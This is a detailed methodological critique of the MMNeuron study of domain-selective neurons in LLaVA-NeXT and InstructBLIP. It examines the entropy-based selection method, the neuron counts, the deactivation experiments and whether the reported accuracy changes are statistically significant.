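# Neurons selective for medical, remote-sensing, driving and document images in multimodal models

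## How vision-language models process an image, and what counts as a neuron

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a question and answers in text. Developers usually build one by training a connecting piece between two existing networks, one trained on images and the other on text. The same general-purpose model accepts a holiday photo, a chest X-ray, an aerial photograph, the view through a windscreen or a scanned letter. These kinds of image differ in source and use, and researchers call them domains.

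Some neurons, the units inside these models, fire much more often on one or two domains than on the rest. In *MMNeuron* (EMNLP 2024), Huo, Yan and colleagues reported what they believed was the first search for such neurons. They borrowed the idea from research on multilingual text models, where certain neurons fire mainly on one language. After switching the neurons off in two open models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, they concluded that these models may not make full use of the domain information they receive.

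That conclusion combines two questions. The first is whether the neurons are selective for a domain and whether the model needs them to answer. The second is whether the language model uses the information it receives from the vision side. The answers can differ, since a model might do well without its selective neurons and still use the domain information because other neurons carry it too.

### From pixels to an answer

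The remote-sensing test data pair overhead images with questions, such as a photograph of a city block with "How many buildings are there?" Huo and colleagues used the high-resolution set from *RSVQA*, for which Lobry, Marcos and colleagues (2020) cut aerial photographs from the US Geological Survey into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. Each pixel covers 15 centimetres, so each tile covers a square about 77 metres on a side. Huo and colleagues mention satellites in their definition of the domain, but this set consists of aerial photographs.

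In LLaVA-NeXT, the tile first enters the vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and, over 24 layers, turns them into feature vectors, roughly one per patch. The announcement *LLaVA-NeXT* (2024) gives a maximum input size of 672 by 672 pixels, four times as many as the previous version allowed, so the tile keeps its detail.

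A small network called the projector then converts each feature vector into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the format the language model uses to represent a word. The converted image vectors join the vectors for the words of the question in one sequence, and the language model processes both kinds in the same way. The language model is Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA family. Each of its 32 layers updates the vector at every position, called the hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and generates its answer one piece at a time.

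InstructBLIP follows the same outline, but its projector is a Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned query vectors that extract information from the encoder's output. The question also goes into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the queries and steers them towards relevant features (*InstructBLIP*, 2023). If a user asks about roads instead of buildings, Vicuna receives different visual vectors for the same tile, whereas in LLaVA-NeXT the vectors entering the language model would be identical. A Q-Former neuron that fires mostly on remote-sensing data may therefore be responding to the wording of the questions as much as to the images.

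InstructBLIP also froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the parts in between, so the neurons in its copy of Vicuna got their weights from text alone. If one of these neurons fires mainly on driving scenes, it was not trained to do so on images of them. Presumably the Q-Former's output for an image of a road resembles something that already activated the neuron in text.

### The feed-forward neuron and its gated form

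Each transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The neurons in question sit in the feed-forward network, whose output Huo and colleagues write as

act(hW₁)W₂

Here h is the hidden state that enters the network, a vector of d numbers. The matrix W₁ turns it into s numbers, the activation function "act" transforms each one individually, and W₂ turns the results back into a vector of length d, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Each of the s numbers after the activation function is one neuron. The network multiplies the j-th row of W₂ by the value of neuron j and adds the product to the output, so the neuron's value determines how far the hidden state moves along the fixed direction given by that row.

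Huo and colleagues count a neuron as active on a token (one position in the sequence) when its value exceeds zero. This convention comes from an older activation function, ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing. Current models use smoother functions that let small negative values through, so an inactive neuron in these models has a value near zero or slightly negative. Vicuna's function, Swish, multiplies a number by its sigmoid and has a minimum of about −0.28.

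The formula fits CLIP's encoder as it stands, but Vicuna has a gated feed-forward network called SwiGLU. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) defines it as

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

where x is the input and ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. There are now two matrices on the way in. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) labels W the gate projection, V the up projection and W₂ the down projection, and describes SwiGLU as the most widely used variant in recent language models. LLaMA and Qwen both adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), so the point carries over to most later vision-language models built on such language models.

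Because a neuron is an output of the activation function, a neuron in Vicuna is a gate unit. Setting that unit to zero switches off the whole channel, since the gate is multiplied by the matching up value. The sign of the gate is a less reliable guide to whether the neuron is contributing anything. If the gate receives an input of 2, Swish returns 1.76 and the neuron counts as active, but with an up value of 0.01 the product is only 0.018. If the gate receives −1, Swish returns −0.27 and the neuron counts as inactive, but with an up value of 5 the product is −1.34, over seventy times larger in size. How often such cases occur has to be measured, and the count of active tokens cannot show it because it leaves out the up value.

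Huo and colleagues give a total of 454.7 thousand neurons for LLaVA-NeXT, and the layer sizes reproduce it:

| Module | Layers × neurons per layer | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder (CLIP) | 24 × 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Projector | 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Language model (Vicuna-7B) | 32 × 11,008 | 352,256 |
| Total | | 454,656 |

More than three quarters of the neurons are in the language model. *MMNeuron* describes LLaVA's projector in one place as a simple linear layer, but the neuron count in the projector's row shows that it isn't purely linear, because a linear layer has no activation function and so no neurons to count. InstructBLIP's published total is 665.6 thousand neurons. Its Vicuna model is the same size as LLaVA's, so about 313,000 of those neurons are in its larger vision encoder and its Q-Former.

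### Five datasets, one for each domain

To find selective neurons and to test their importance, Huo and colleagues let one question-answering dataset stand for each domain.

| Domain | Dataset | Example question | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scenes | VQAv2 | "What is the woman doing?" | Agreement with human answers |
| Medical | PMC-VQA | "What type of radiographs are shown in the image?" | Correct letter out of four |
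| Remote sensing | RS-VQA | "How many buildings are there?" | Agreement with map data |
| Driving | LingoQA | "What color are the traffic lights showing?" | Verdict of a trained judge |
| Documents | DocVQA | "Which company address is mentioned on the letter?" | Edit similarity |

For each dataset, it is useful to know how well a model can score without the image, because switching off visual neurons is unlikely to lower accuracy below that level unless it also damages the model more generally.

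VQAv2 was created because guessing answers without the image scored too high on its predecessor. In the earlier dataset, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% on those questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) looked for a second, similar photograph for each question that would change its answer, and collected ten human answers for each new pairing of question and photograph. A model trained on the balanced set but given only the questions still scored 43%.

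The medical questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing "B" would score about 31% because the correct answers are unevenly distributed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-VQA*, had ChatGPT write the questions from figure captions in biomedical papers, then discarded those that a text-only model could answer. On the 2,000 test questions they checked by hand, the language model LLaMA scored 30.8% without images, and the best model they trained on the dataset scored only 40.3%. That 9.5-point gap leaves little room for a few neurons to make a visible difference.

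Lobry and colleagues used a program to generate the remote-sensing questions from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and computed the answers from the same source. The questions concern counts, presence, areas and comparisons. Some are odd, such as whether there are more buildings above a circular religious site than roads in the image. The photographs date from 2000 to 2016, so a model can lose a point for correctly describing a building that is no longer on the map.

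*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 500 test questions about 100 short clips from a car's front camera, with two human answers to each question. A text classifier, Lingo-Judge, takes the question, one human answer and the model's answer, and scores whether the model's answer is correct. It does this for both human answers and keeps the higher score. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the official protocol counts the answer as correct if the higher raw score exceeds zero.

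Lingo-Judge scores answers without access to the video. It accepted one model's answer that no vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, although the human answer was that there was no zebra crossing. It agreed with human markers 95% of the time on held-out answers, but it is much more lenient with models whose style is unfamiliar. It gave an earlier LLaVA 49.4% where people gave 39%, and Fuyu 45.4% where people gave under 18%. Marcu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Vicuna model on the driving questions without images, and it scored 38.8%. Small score changes on this dataset are therefore less trustworthy than small changes on the others.

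*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) is the cleanest of the five in this respect. Its pages come from an archive of industry documents, mostly from 1960 to 2000, and workers wrote questions whose answers appear word for word on the page. The metric, average normalized Levenshtein similarity, divides the number of single-character edits between the model's answer and the correct one by the length of the longer string, then subtracts the result from one. In the standard version, similarity below one half counts as zero. A model that reads the ZIP code 80202 as 80203 gets 0.8, while exact matching would give it zero. Always giving the most common answer from the training data earns 0.017 out of 1, against 0.981 for people, so almost all of a model's score has to come from the page.

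Huo and colleagues cut the other evaluation sets to roughly the size of LingoQA. They gave the model several frames with each driving question and, when measuring accuracy, added a paragraph to tell it that it is an assistant installed in a car. Because each domain has only one dataset, neurons selective for driving can't be distinguished from neurons selective for LingoQA, including its camera and its use of several images at once.

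### Why firing is not the same as mattering

Recording when neurons fire shows a correlation between their firing and the domain of the input. Huo and colleagues rank neurons by an entropy score, which is low when a neuron's firing is concentrated in a few domains. The score does not take the model's answer into account.

A neuron can be selective for a type of image without affecting the model's answers. For example, a neuron that fires whenever a picture has no horizon would be active on nearly every overhead tile and quiet on most street scenes, so it would look like a remote-sensing neuron, but the model might not use it to count buildings. In LLaVA's standard configuration, the total above includes 4,096 neurons in the last layer of the vision encoder. Any of them may be highly selective, but they cannot affect the answer because the projector takes its input from the second-to-last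 layer.

To test whether the chosen neurons are necessary, an experimenter runs the model again with those neurons set to zero on every token and compares the answers. If accuracy falls, the neurons had some causal role, but it may have little to do with the domain, since removing hundreds of neurons of any kind can disturb a network. To rule that out, the experimenter has to repeat the test with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, and check whether deactivating the original set also lowers performance on other domains.

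If intervening on the neurons changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The neurons may carry nothing the task requires, or they may carry information that the model uses but that other neurons duplicate. The model may also have been answering the questions from their wording alone, or getting them wrong, before the intervention.

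## Finding domain-selective neurons by the entropy of their firing

Huo and colleagues adapted their method from *Language-Specific Neurons*, in which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked whether multilingual text models such as LLaMA-2 have separate neurons for separate languages. They ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through each model, using 100 million tokens per language, and recorded how often every neuron was active for each language. They then picked the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two languages. They called their measure of concentration language activation probability entropy, or LAPE.

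Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and had GPT-4 grade its answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The average score for Chinese fell from 4.30 to 2.46, while the average for Vietnamese fell only from 3.70 to 3.64. Switching off random neurons left the Chinese score at 4.18. Related languages were harder to separate. With the French neurons off, the French score fell by 1.69 points and the Spanish score by 1.22.

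Huo and colleagues replaced the languages with image domains and kept most of the recipe.

### From firing rates to an entropy score

The procedure starts with image-question pairs from the five datasets, about 20 million tokens per domain in LLaVA-NeXT. Because Huo and colleagues matched the domains by tokens, the number of samples varies, from about 10,000 for documents to 21,000 for common scenes. At this stage the model receives only the image and the plain question. Huo and colleagues add the chat template and the paragraph about being installed in a car when they measure accuracy, so neither affected which neurons they selected.

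For each neuron, they count the tokens in domain i on which it is active (Mᵢ) and divide by the number of tokens it received from that domain (Nᵢ). This is the activation probability:

pᵢ = Mᵢ / Nᵢ

They then divide each of the five probabilities by their sum, so that the results add up to one:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

The entropy of these normalised values is the neuron's domain activation probability entropy, or DAPE:

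DAPE = −(p′₁ ln p′₁ + … + p′₅ ln p′₅)

The entropy ranges from 0, for a neuron active in only one domain, to ln 5 (about 1.61), for a neuron equally active in all five.

Because firing patterns differ between modules, Huo and colleagues rank each module's neurons separately and keep the 1% with the lowest entropy. They then assign each neuron to every domain in which its activation probability exceeds a threshold, so one neuron can count as both a medical neuron and a document neuron.

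A threshold is necessary because entropy is calculated from normalised firing rates, which don't show how often a neuron fires overall. Suppose a neuron is active on 2% of the tokens in each of four domains and on 40% of the tokens in remote sensing. Its rates add up to 0.48, so its normalised values are 0.042 four times and 0.833 once, and its entropy is 0.68. A second neuron is active on 0.1% of the tokens in each of the four domains and on 2% in remote sensing. Its normalised values are the same, so its entropy is also 0.68, even though it is inactive on 98% of remote-sensing tokens.

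Tang and colleagues set their threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the largest LLaMA-2. So a neuron had to be active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language, and both neurons in the example would fall below that threshold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, reports similar values of 0.531 and 0.554 for two other models and describes the method as highly dependent on such thresholds. Huo and colleagues call their threshold "predefined" but do not give its value.

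The order of the steps can also change the result. The procedure in *Language Arithmetics* (2025) first discards every neuron that never exceeds the threshold, then takes the lowest entropies among the rest. tvkain's *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, an unofficial script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does the same. Huo and colleagues describe ranking first and applying the threshold afterwards. Taken literally, this would let rarely active neurons into the lowest 1% and then leave them without a domain. Ranking first would also cause a problem in the vision encoders, where Huo and colleagues found "silent" neurons that stayed inactive on every image. A silent neuron's rates add up to zero, so normalising them means dividing zero by zero, and the neuron has no entropy unless the program removes it or handles it separately.

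The text of *MMNeuron* introduces the normalised values to compute their entropy, but the printed equation for DAPE uses the raw rates. Tang and colleagues use the normalised values in their equation, as does the restatement of LAPE in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

The two versions would pick very different neurons. With raw rates, the first neuron in the example still scores 0.68, by coincidence, but the second drops to 0.11, making it look far more selective. A neuron would score 0 if it were active on every token of every domain or never active at all. The lowest 1% would therefore consist largely of neurons that are almost always off, which could not pass a firing threshold, or almost always on, which would pass it in all five domains. But only 423 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model count as document neurons, so at most 423 of the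 roughly 3,522 selected neurons can belong to all five domains. The published counts fit the normalised formula better, and the printed equation is probably a mistake, though only the code behind the counts could settle it.

### The counts and how far they depend on the cutoff

Huo and colleagues repeated the selection with a cutoff of 5% and ran it on a larger LLaVA-NeXT built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. In cells with two numbers, the first is the count at the 1% cutoff and the second is the count at 5%. The counts for the 13B model are for the 1% cutoff only.

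| Model and module | Common | Medical | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, vision encoder | 65 / 1,709 | 233 / 2,103 | 168 / 1,789 | 409 / 3,046 | 465 / 2,527 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, projector | 8 / 106 | 13 / 120 | 13 / 128 | 11 / 87 | 20 / 102 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B, language model | 683 / 9,775 | 915 / 10,839 | 1,536 / 11,326 | 423 / 7,445 | 2,120 / 12,893 |
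| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 94 / 1,656 | 488 / 2,868 | 279 / 2,927 | 916 / 4,402 | 891 / 5,212 |
| InstructBLIP, Q-Former | 39 / 526 | 206 / 927 | 334 / 1,925 | 175 / 902 | 72 / 949 |
| InstructBLIP, language model | 410 / 4,269 | 774 / 4,303 | 1,567 / 8,113 | 556 / 3,350 | 1,419 / 8,911 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, vision encoder | 65 | 224 | 156 | 430 | 438 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, projector | 2 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
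| LLaVA-NeXT 13B, language model | 992 | 1,276 | 2,518 | 605 | 3,289 |

These counts show how the domains divide a fixed quota, so one domain can gain a larger share only if others get less. They don't estimate how many selective neurons exist, because Huo and colleagues chose to keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and any network has a lowest 1%. If someone split a single dataset at random into five parts and called them domains, the procedure would still select 1% of the neurons, with entropies close to 1.61.

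The leading domain also changes between the 1% and 5% cutoffs in four of the six modules of the two smaller models. In LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder, remote sensing leads at 1% and documents lead at 5%. The reverse is true in InstructBLIP's encoder. InstructBLIP's language model has more driving neurons than remote-sensing neurons at 1% and fewer at 5%. Only remote sensing in LLaVA-NeXT's language model and driving in the Q-Former lead at both cutoffs. The gaps between domains also shrink at 5%. In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, remote sensing has five times as many neurons as documents at 1%, but only 1.7 times as many at 5%.

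Remote-sensing neurons make up about 0.6% of the language model's neurons in both the 7B and 13B models, although the 13B model's language model has about 553,000 neurons and the 7B's has 352,000. The domains also rank in the same order in both. The counts in the two vision encoders are nearly identical, but this is weak evidence of consistency across model sizes because both encoders share the same CLIP design, so the larger model mostly repeats the measurement.

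### One neuron, several domains

The five domain counts for LLaMA-NeXT's language model at 1% add up to 5,677, but the lowest 1% of the module's neurons by entropy contains only about 3,522, so each selected neuron belongs to at least 1.6 domains on average. The method allows this overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if its entropy is low. Tang and colleagues' per-language counts for the largest LLaMA-2 also overlap, adding up to 34,527 for about 23,000 neurons. About a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, probably because the two writing systems share characters.

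At 5%, the domains overlap so much that it is hard to call the neurons "specific". The five domain counts for the same language model add up to 52,278, but only about 17,600 neurons are selected, so the average selected neuron belongs to about three domains. Some neurons could still be exclusive to one domain if others belong to all five, but at most 7,445 can belong to all five, because only that many count as document neurons. Given that limit, even the arrangement with the most single-domain neurons leaves just over half of the selected neurons in more than one domain, and most of those in four or five.

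Tang and colleagues' choice of threshold would explain this. The language model has 352,256 neurons, which gives about 1.76 million activation probabilities across the five domains. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these, so 5% of them, or about 88,000, lie above it. If Huo and colleagues used the same threshold, the 52,278 assignments at the 5% cutoff cover almost 60% of the cases in which a neuron exceeds the threshold in a domain. At that cutoff, the procedure takes most of the frequently active neurons and leaves out those that fire most evenly across domains. The 1% cutoff is much more selective, covering just over 6% of the cases.

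InstructBLIP has less overlap. Selected neurons in its language model average 1.3 domains each at 1% and 1.6 at 5%. Huo and colleagues don't break the overlap down by pairs of domains, so it's unclear from the counts whether driving neurons are mostly shared with common scenes, as one might expect since both datasets contain streets.

Overlap between domains makes any experiment that switches the neurons off harder to interpret. If many remote-sensing neurons are also driving neurons, removing them also removes driving neurons, so a drop in remote-sensing accuracy would not show that the loss is specific to that domain.

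### Depth in the vision encoder

In both vision encoders, the selective neurons lie mainly in the shallow and middle layers, and document neurons are concentrated near the input. Huo and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that deeper layers of visual networks respond to more abstract concepts. They argue that documents consist largely of lines and shapes, which early layers can detect, while medical and remote-sensing images may contain more high-level concepts such as organs and buildings.

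This makes sense for documents, because dark strokes on white paper differ from a photograph in ways that a very early layer could pick up. The argument is weaker for the other domains, because Huo and colleagues did not measure how abstract a pattern each neuron responds to. An aerial photograph also differs from a street photograph in simple ways, such as its texture and lack of sky.

Differences in firing rates between layers could produce a similar pattern. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy are chosen from the whole encoder, so a layer in which few neurons exceed the threshold will contribute little, however selective its neurons are. Huo and colleagues separated the modules because their activation patterns differ, and the same reasoning applies to layers. Choosing the lowest 1% within each layer and comparing the domains there would remove this effect.

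One consequence is useful for the next experiment. If most selective neurons lie in the shallow and middle layers, few of them can be in the encoder's last layer, which has no influence on LLaVA-NeXT's answers, and switching off the encoder's selective neurons should at least be able to change what the language model receives. (Their distribution over the language model's layers is the basis of a separate claim about stages of processing.)

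### Do more neurons mean a harder domain?

Huo and colleagues argue that a high count of domain-selective neurons may mean that a domain places greater demands on the model, and that a low count indicates more general features. On this reading, remote sensing, documents and medicine are visually harder for the models than common scenes and driving, and InstructBLIP has trouble with the questions about driving.

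They cite Tang and colleagues for the second half of this, but Tang and colleagues were speculating. They found only 836 English neurons in the largest LLaMA-2, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each of the other six languages, and suggested that the model needs fewer dedicated neurons for English because English is its dominant language. They did not test whether the number of neurons is related to a language's difficulty.

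The accuracies that Huo and colleagues report before switching off any neurons allow a rough test of whether more neurons mean a harder image domain. If they do, a model that does worse in a domain should have more neurons for it. The two smaller models can be compared fairly because their language models are the same size.

| Domain | Score, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Score, InstructBLIP | Language-model neurons, LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Language-model neurons, InstructBLIP |
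|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 74.9 | 66.1 | 683 | 410 |
| Medical | 34.4 | 28.1 | 915 | 774 |
| Driving | 20.6 | 20.6 | 1,536 | 1,567 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 24.0 | 423 | 556 |
| Remote sensing | 42.5 | 34.7 | 2,120 | 1,419 |

Documents and driving fit the prediction, with driving showing equal scores and nearly equal neuron counts. But InstructBLIP is also worse at common scenes, medical images and remote sensing, and it has fewer neurons for all three. Using each domain's share of the total instead of the raw count evens out the medical figures, but common scenes and remote sensing still contradict the prediction.

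The 13B model's results don't fit the hypothesis either. It scores 54.2% on remote sensing, almost twelve points more than the 7B model, with nearly the same proportion of remote-sensing neurons. Its driving score is 37.2%, against 20.6% for the 7B model, while the proportion of driving neurons rises only slightly, from 0.44% to 0.46%. Part of the driving gain could come from the automatic judge, which is sensitive to a model's style of answering, but that can't explain the remote-sensing gain. Difficulty may still influence the counts, but they are a poor guide to it, and something else must account for much of their variation.

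The wording of the questions is one possible explanation for the remote-sensing lead, and how plausible it is depends on the model. In LLaVA-NeXT, the question never enters the vision encoder or the projector. In the language model, it comes after the image, and each position can only draw on earlier ones, so the wording cannot affect any neuron's activity at the image positions. It can only affect activity at the question's own positions, which are few. Twenty million tokens over 10,000 to 21,000 samples is about 950 to 2,000 tokens per sample, nearly all of them from the image. A neuron that was active on every token of a fifteen-token question and nowhere else would have an activation probability of less than 2%. Wording therefore can't account for much of the remote-sensing lead in LLaVA-NeXT, unless the threshold was very low.

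In InstructBLIP, neurons that seem selective for a domain's images could well be responding to the wording of its questions. The standard Q-Former passes only 32 vectors per image to the language model, so a fifteen-token question makes up almost a third of the sequence. The Q-Former also receives the question directly. Since a program generates the remote-sensing questions, the same phrases presumably recur thousands of times, and a neuron that responds to one of them could look like a remote-sensing neuron. The driving questions also have their own vocabulary. Driving ranks fourth of the five domains in InstructBLIP's vision encoder but first in the Q-Former and the language model. Huo and colleagues infer from this that the model handles driving images well and struggles with the questions. But unusual wording alone can produce the same pattern, even if the model understands it perfectly.

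The driving samples also contain several images per question, which could affect the results in LLaVA-NeXT too. Its vision encoder can process each frame separately, so the number of frames should make little difference there, and driving ranks fourth. In the language model, where the frames form one long sequence, driving ranks second. Tang and colleagues mention earlier evidence that some feed-forward neurons encode position. If a neuron is mostly active late in a long sequence, and only the driving samples are that long, the procedure will classify it as a driving neuron. Running the driving questions with a single frame would be an easy way to check for this.

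For remote sensing, the uniformity of the images is probably the more important factor. The activation probability is an average over a whole domain, so it favors neurons that detect a pattern found in nearly every image. Suppose two neurons are each active on 60% of the tokens in any image that contains their pattern. One responds to horses, which appear in perhaps 2% of everyday photographs, so its rate for common scenes is 0.012. The other responds to rooftops seen from above, which might appear in 90% of the aerial tiles, so its rate for remote sensing is 0.54. Both are equally selective for what they detect, but only the second would pass Tang and colleagues' threshold. The remote-sensing tiles share one viewpoint, one scale and a few sources, while the everyday photographs show almost anything. We would therefore expect a large count for remote sensing and a small one for common scenes,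 whether or not aerial images are hard.

The result also depends on which domains are compared. The neuron with rates of 0.02 in four domains and 0.40 in remote sensing has an entropy of 0.68. If the study added a second aerial dataset as a sixth domain and the neuron was active on 40% of that dataset's tokens too, its entropy would rise to 1.06, and it might no longer be in the lowest 1% even though the neuron itself had not changed. Neurons that respond to common scenes are less likely to be selected for the same reason. Everyday photographs include streets, signs and printed text, so neurons that respond to these are likely to be active in other domains as well.

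Several of these rival explanations arise because a single dataset represents each domain. Huo and colleagues show that CLIP's image features form separate clusters for the five domains, but each dataset also has its own cameras, resolutions and file histories, so the clusters would look the same if the encoder were separating datasets. Sampling error is a minor concern by comparison. Even if all the tokens in an image behaved alike, a rate of 0.02 measured on 10,000 independent images would have a standard error of only 0.0014. More images from the same source would reduce that error, but they would not make the neuron any more likely to respond to aerial photographs from another country.

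Research on language neurons has a similar difficulty, because a neuron that seems selective for a language may be responding to its script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* calls the neurons that LAPE finds "language-associated", a more cautious term than "language-specific". For images, the remedy would be to select neurons on one dataset and measure their firing on another from the same domain. There would be good reason to call the remote-sensing neurons selective for remote sensing if they were also highly active on satellite pictures from a different sensor, with differently worded questions, and mostly inactive on everyday photographs. If they were active only on the US Geological Survey tiles, they would be selective for that collection rather than for remote sensing in general.

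## What happens to accuracy when the neurons are switched off

Huo and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and asked the models the questions again. They tested each domain only with its own neurons off, so the models answered medical questions with the medical neurons off. They did this for one module at a time and then for all modules together, using the neurons from the 1% cutoff. The table gives the main results for the four specialised domains. Scores are percentages, and the document score is the edit similarity multiplied by 100.

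| Model | Neurons off in | Medical | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | None | 34.4 | 20.6 | 59.2 | 42.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | All modules | 34.5 | 24.2 | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 28.1 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 34.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 33.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Language model | 32.6 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 35.5 |
| InstructBLIP | All modules | 30.9 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
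| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | None | 34.8 | 37.2 | 74.7 | 54.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Vision encoder | 33.8 | 34.0 | 74.4 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Projector | 34.8 | 35.9 | 74.7 | 54.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Language model | 33.8 | 36.2 | 75.4 | 48.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | All modules | 31.8 | 33.5 | 75.0 | 50.2 |

Most scores change by a few points at most, some up and some down. Remote sensing is the only domain where accuracy falls in all three models when the neurons of all modules are off, by 4.0, 1.1 and 4.0 points. Driving rises by 3.6 points in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT and falls by 2.6 in InstructBLIP and 3.7 in the 13B model. Accuracy on common scenes rises slightly in two of the models when their common-scene neurons are off, from 66.1% to 68.6% in InstructBLIP and from 83.6% to 84.1% in the 13B model.

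In their abstract, Huo and colleagues say that manipulating the neurons changes accuracy by at most 10%. They probably mean a relative change, since no score changes by as much as ten percentage points. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT loses 4.0 points on remote sensing, which is 9.4% of its original score and so close to the stated maximum. But some relative changes are larger than 10%. InstructBLIP loses 12.6% of its driving score, while the smaller LLaVA-NeXT gains 17.5% on driving and InstructBLIP gains 16.0% on medical questions when only the language model's neurons are off.

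### How much of the change could be chance

The margin of error depends on the number of questions, which Huo and colleagues describe only as aligned with LingoQA. LingoQA has 500 test questions with two human answers each, so this could mean 500 questions or 1,000 question-answer pairs. Any percentage based on 500 questions is a multiple of 0.2. All the driving scores of the two smaller models in the table are multiples of 0.2, but the remote-sensing score of 42.5 and the medical score of 28.1 are not. Those two test sets therefore probably had a different size, and 1,000 would fit both scores.

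For two separate random samples of n questions, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For remote sensing in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, accuracy falls 4.0 points, from 42.5% (p₁) to 38.5% (p₂). This is the largest loss that Huo and colleagues found in either of the smaller models, but it is within the 95% margin of error, which is ±4.3 points with 1,000 questions (a standard error of 2.2 points) and ±6.1 points with 500.

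This calculation is too pessimistic if the model answered the same questions in both runs, as it presumably did. Only the questions whose verdict changed matter then. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the change is significant at the 5% level when

(b − c) / √(b + c) > 1.96

A drop of 4.0 points on 1,000 questions means that b − c, the number of answers that got worse minus the number that got better, is 40. If 70 got worse and 30 got better, the ratio (b − c)/√(b + c) would be 4.0 and chance would be a poor explanation. If 230 got worse and 190 got better, it would be 1.95, just short of significance. The drop is therefore significant unless more than about 416 of the 1,000 answers switched between right and wrong (or, with 500 questions, more than 104). Huo and colleagues don't report these counts, but anyone with the saved answers could compute them.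 It seems unlikely that two in five answers switched, so the remote-sensing drop is probably a real effect of switching off those neurons. However, switching off any similar number of neurons might have had the same effect.

Huo and colleagues made 60 comparisons, covering three models, five domains and four choices of module. Even if the neurons had no effect on accuracy, about three of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the largest changes are the ones that attract attention.

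The 13B model's results seem to come from far fewer questions. Huo and colleagues don't give the number, so this is inferred from the rounded scores. All nine different scores for common scenes, medical images and remote sensing match a whole number of correct answers out of 201. For example, 54.2% is 109 out of 201 and 48.3% is 97. With 1,000 questions, scores could end in any tenth of a percent, and only about one in five possible scores would also fit 201 questions.

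If the inference is right, the largest drop in the table, 5.9 points on remote sensing with the language model's neurons off, is 12 questions. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of questions, a drop would have to exceed 9.8 points to be significant. If they came from the same questions, the 12-question drop would be significant only if no more than 37 answers changed between right and wrong. The medical drop from 34.8% to 31.8% would be six questions, and it would be significant only if no more than one answer changed from wrong to right. On remote sensing, the model also got four more questions right with the neurons of all modules off than with only the language model's neurons off. Switching off more neurons should not normally help, so differences of this size are probably noise.

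The evidence for a real effect is still strongest in remote sensing, where the score falls in all three models. The average drop, weighted by the precision of each result, is 2.6 points with a margin of error of 2.9, assuming 1,000 questions for each smaller model and 201 for the larger one. That margin again treats the runs as separate samples, so comparing them answer by answer might well confirm a small loss.

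### Scores with little room to fall

The models had very little accuracy to lose on medical images. Always answering "B" on PMC-VQA would score about 31% without using the images. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT scores 34.4%, only about three points higher, and InstructBLIP scores lower, at 28.1%. Switching off neurons that were essential for medical images might therefore barely change either score.

InstructBLIP's medical score rises by 4.5 points, to 32.6%, when the medical neurons in its language model are switched off. This gain exceeds the 4.0-point margin for separate samples of 1,000 questions, so the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for the remote-sensing loss. Taken at face value, it would mean that medical neurons make medical answers worse.

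A simpler explanation could be that the model's preference for certain letters changed. In the dataset of Zhang and colleagues, the correct answer is A for 24% of the questions, B for 31%, C for 29% and D for 16%. A model that guessed only between B and C would score 30%, five points more than one that guessed among all four letters. An intervention that made InstructBLIP avoid D could therefore add several points without helping it use the images better. Counting how often the model chose each letter before and after the intervention would show whether this happened.

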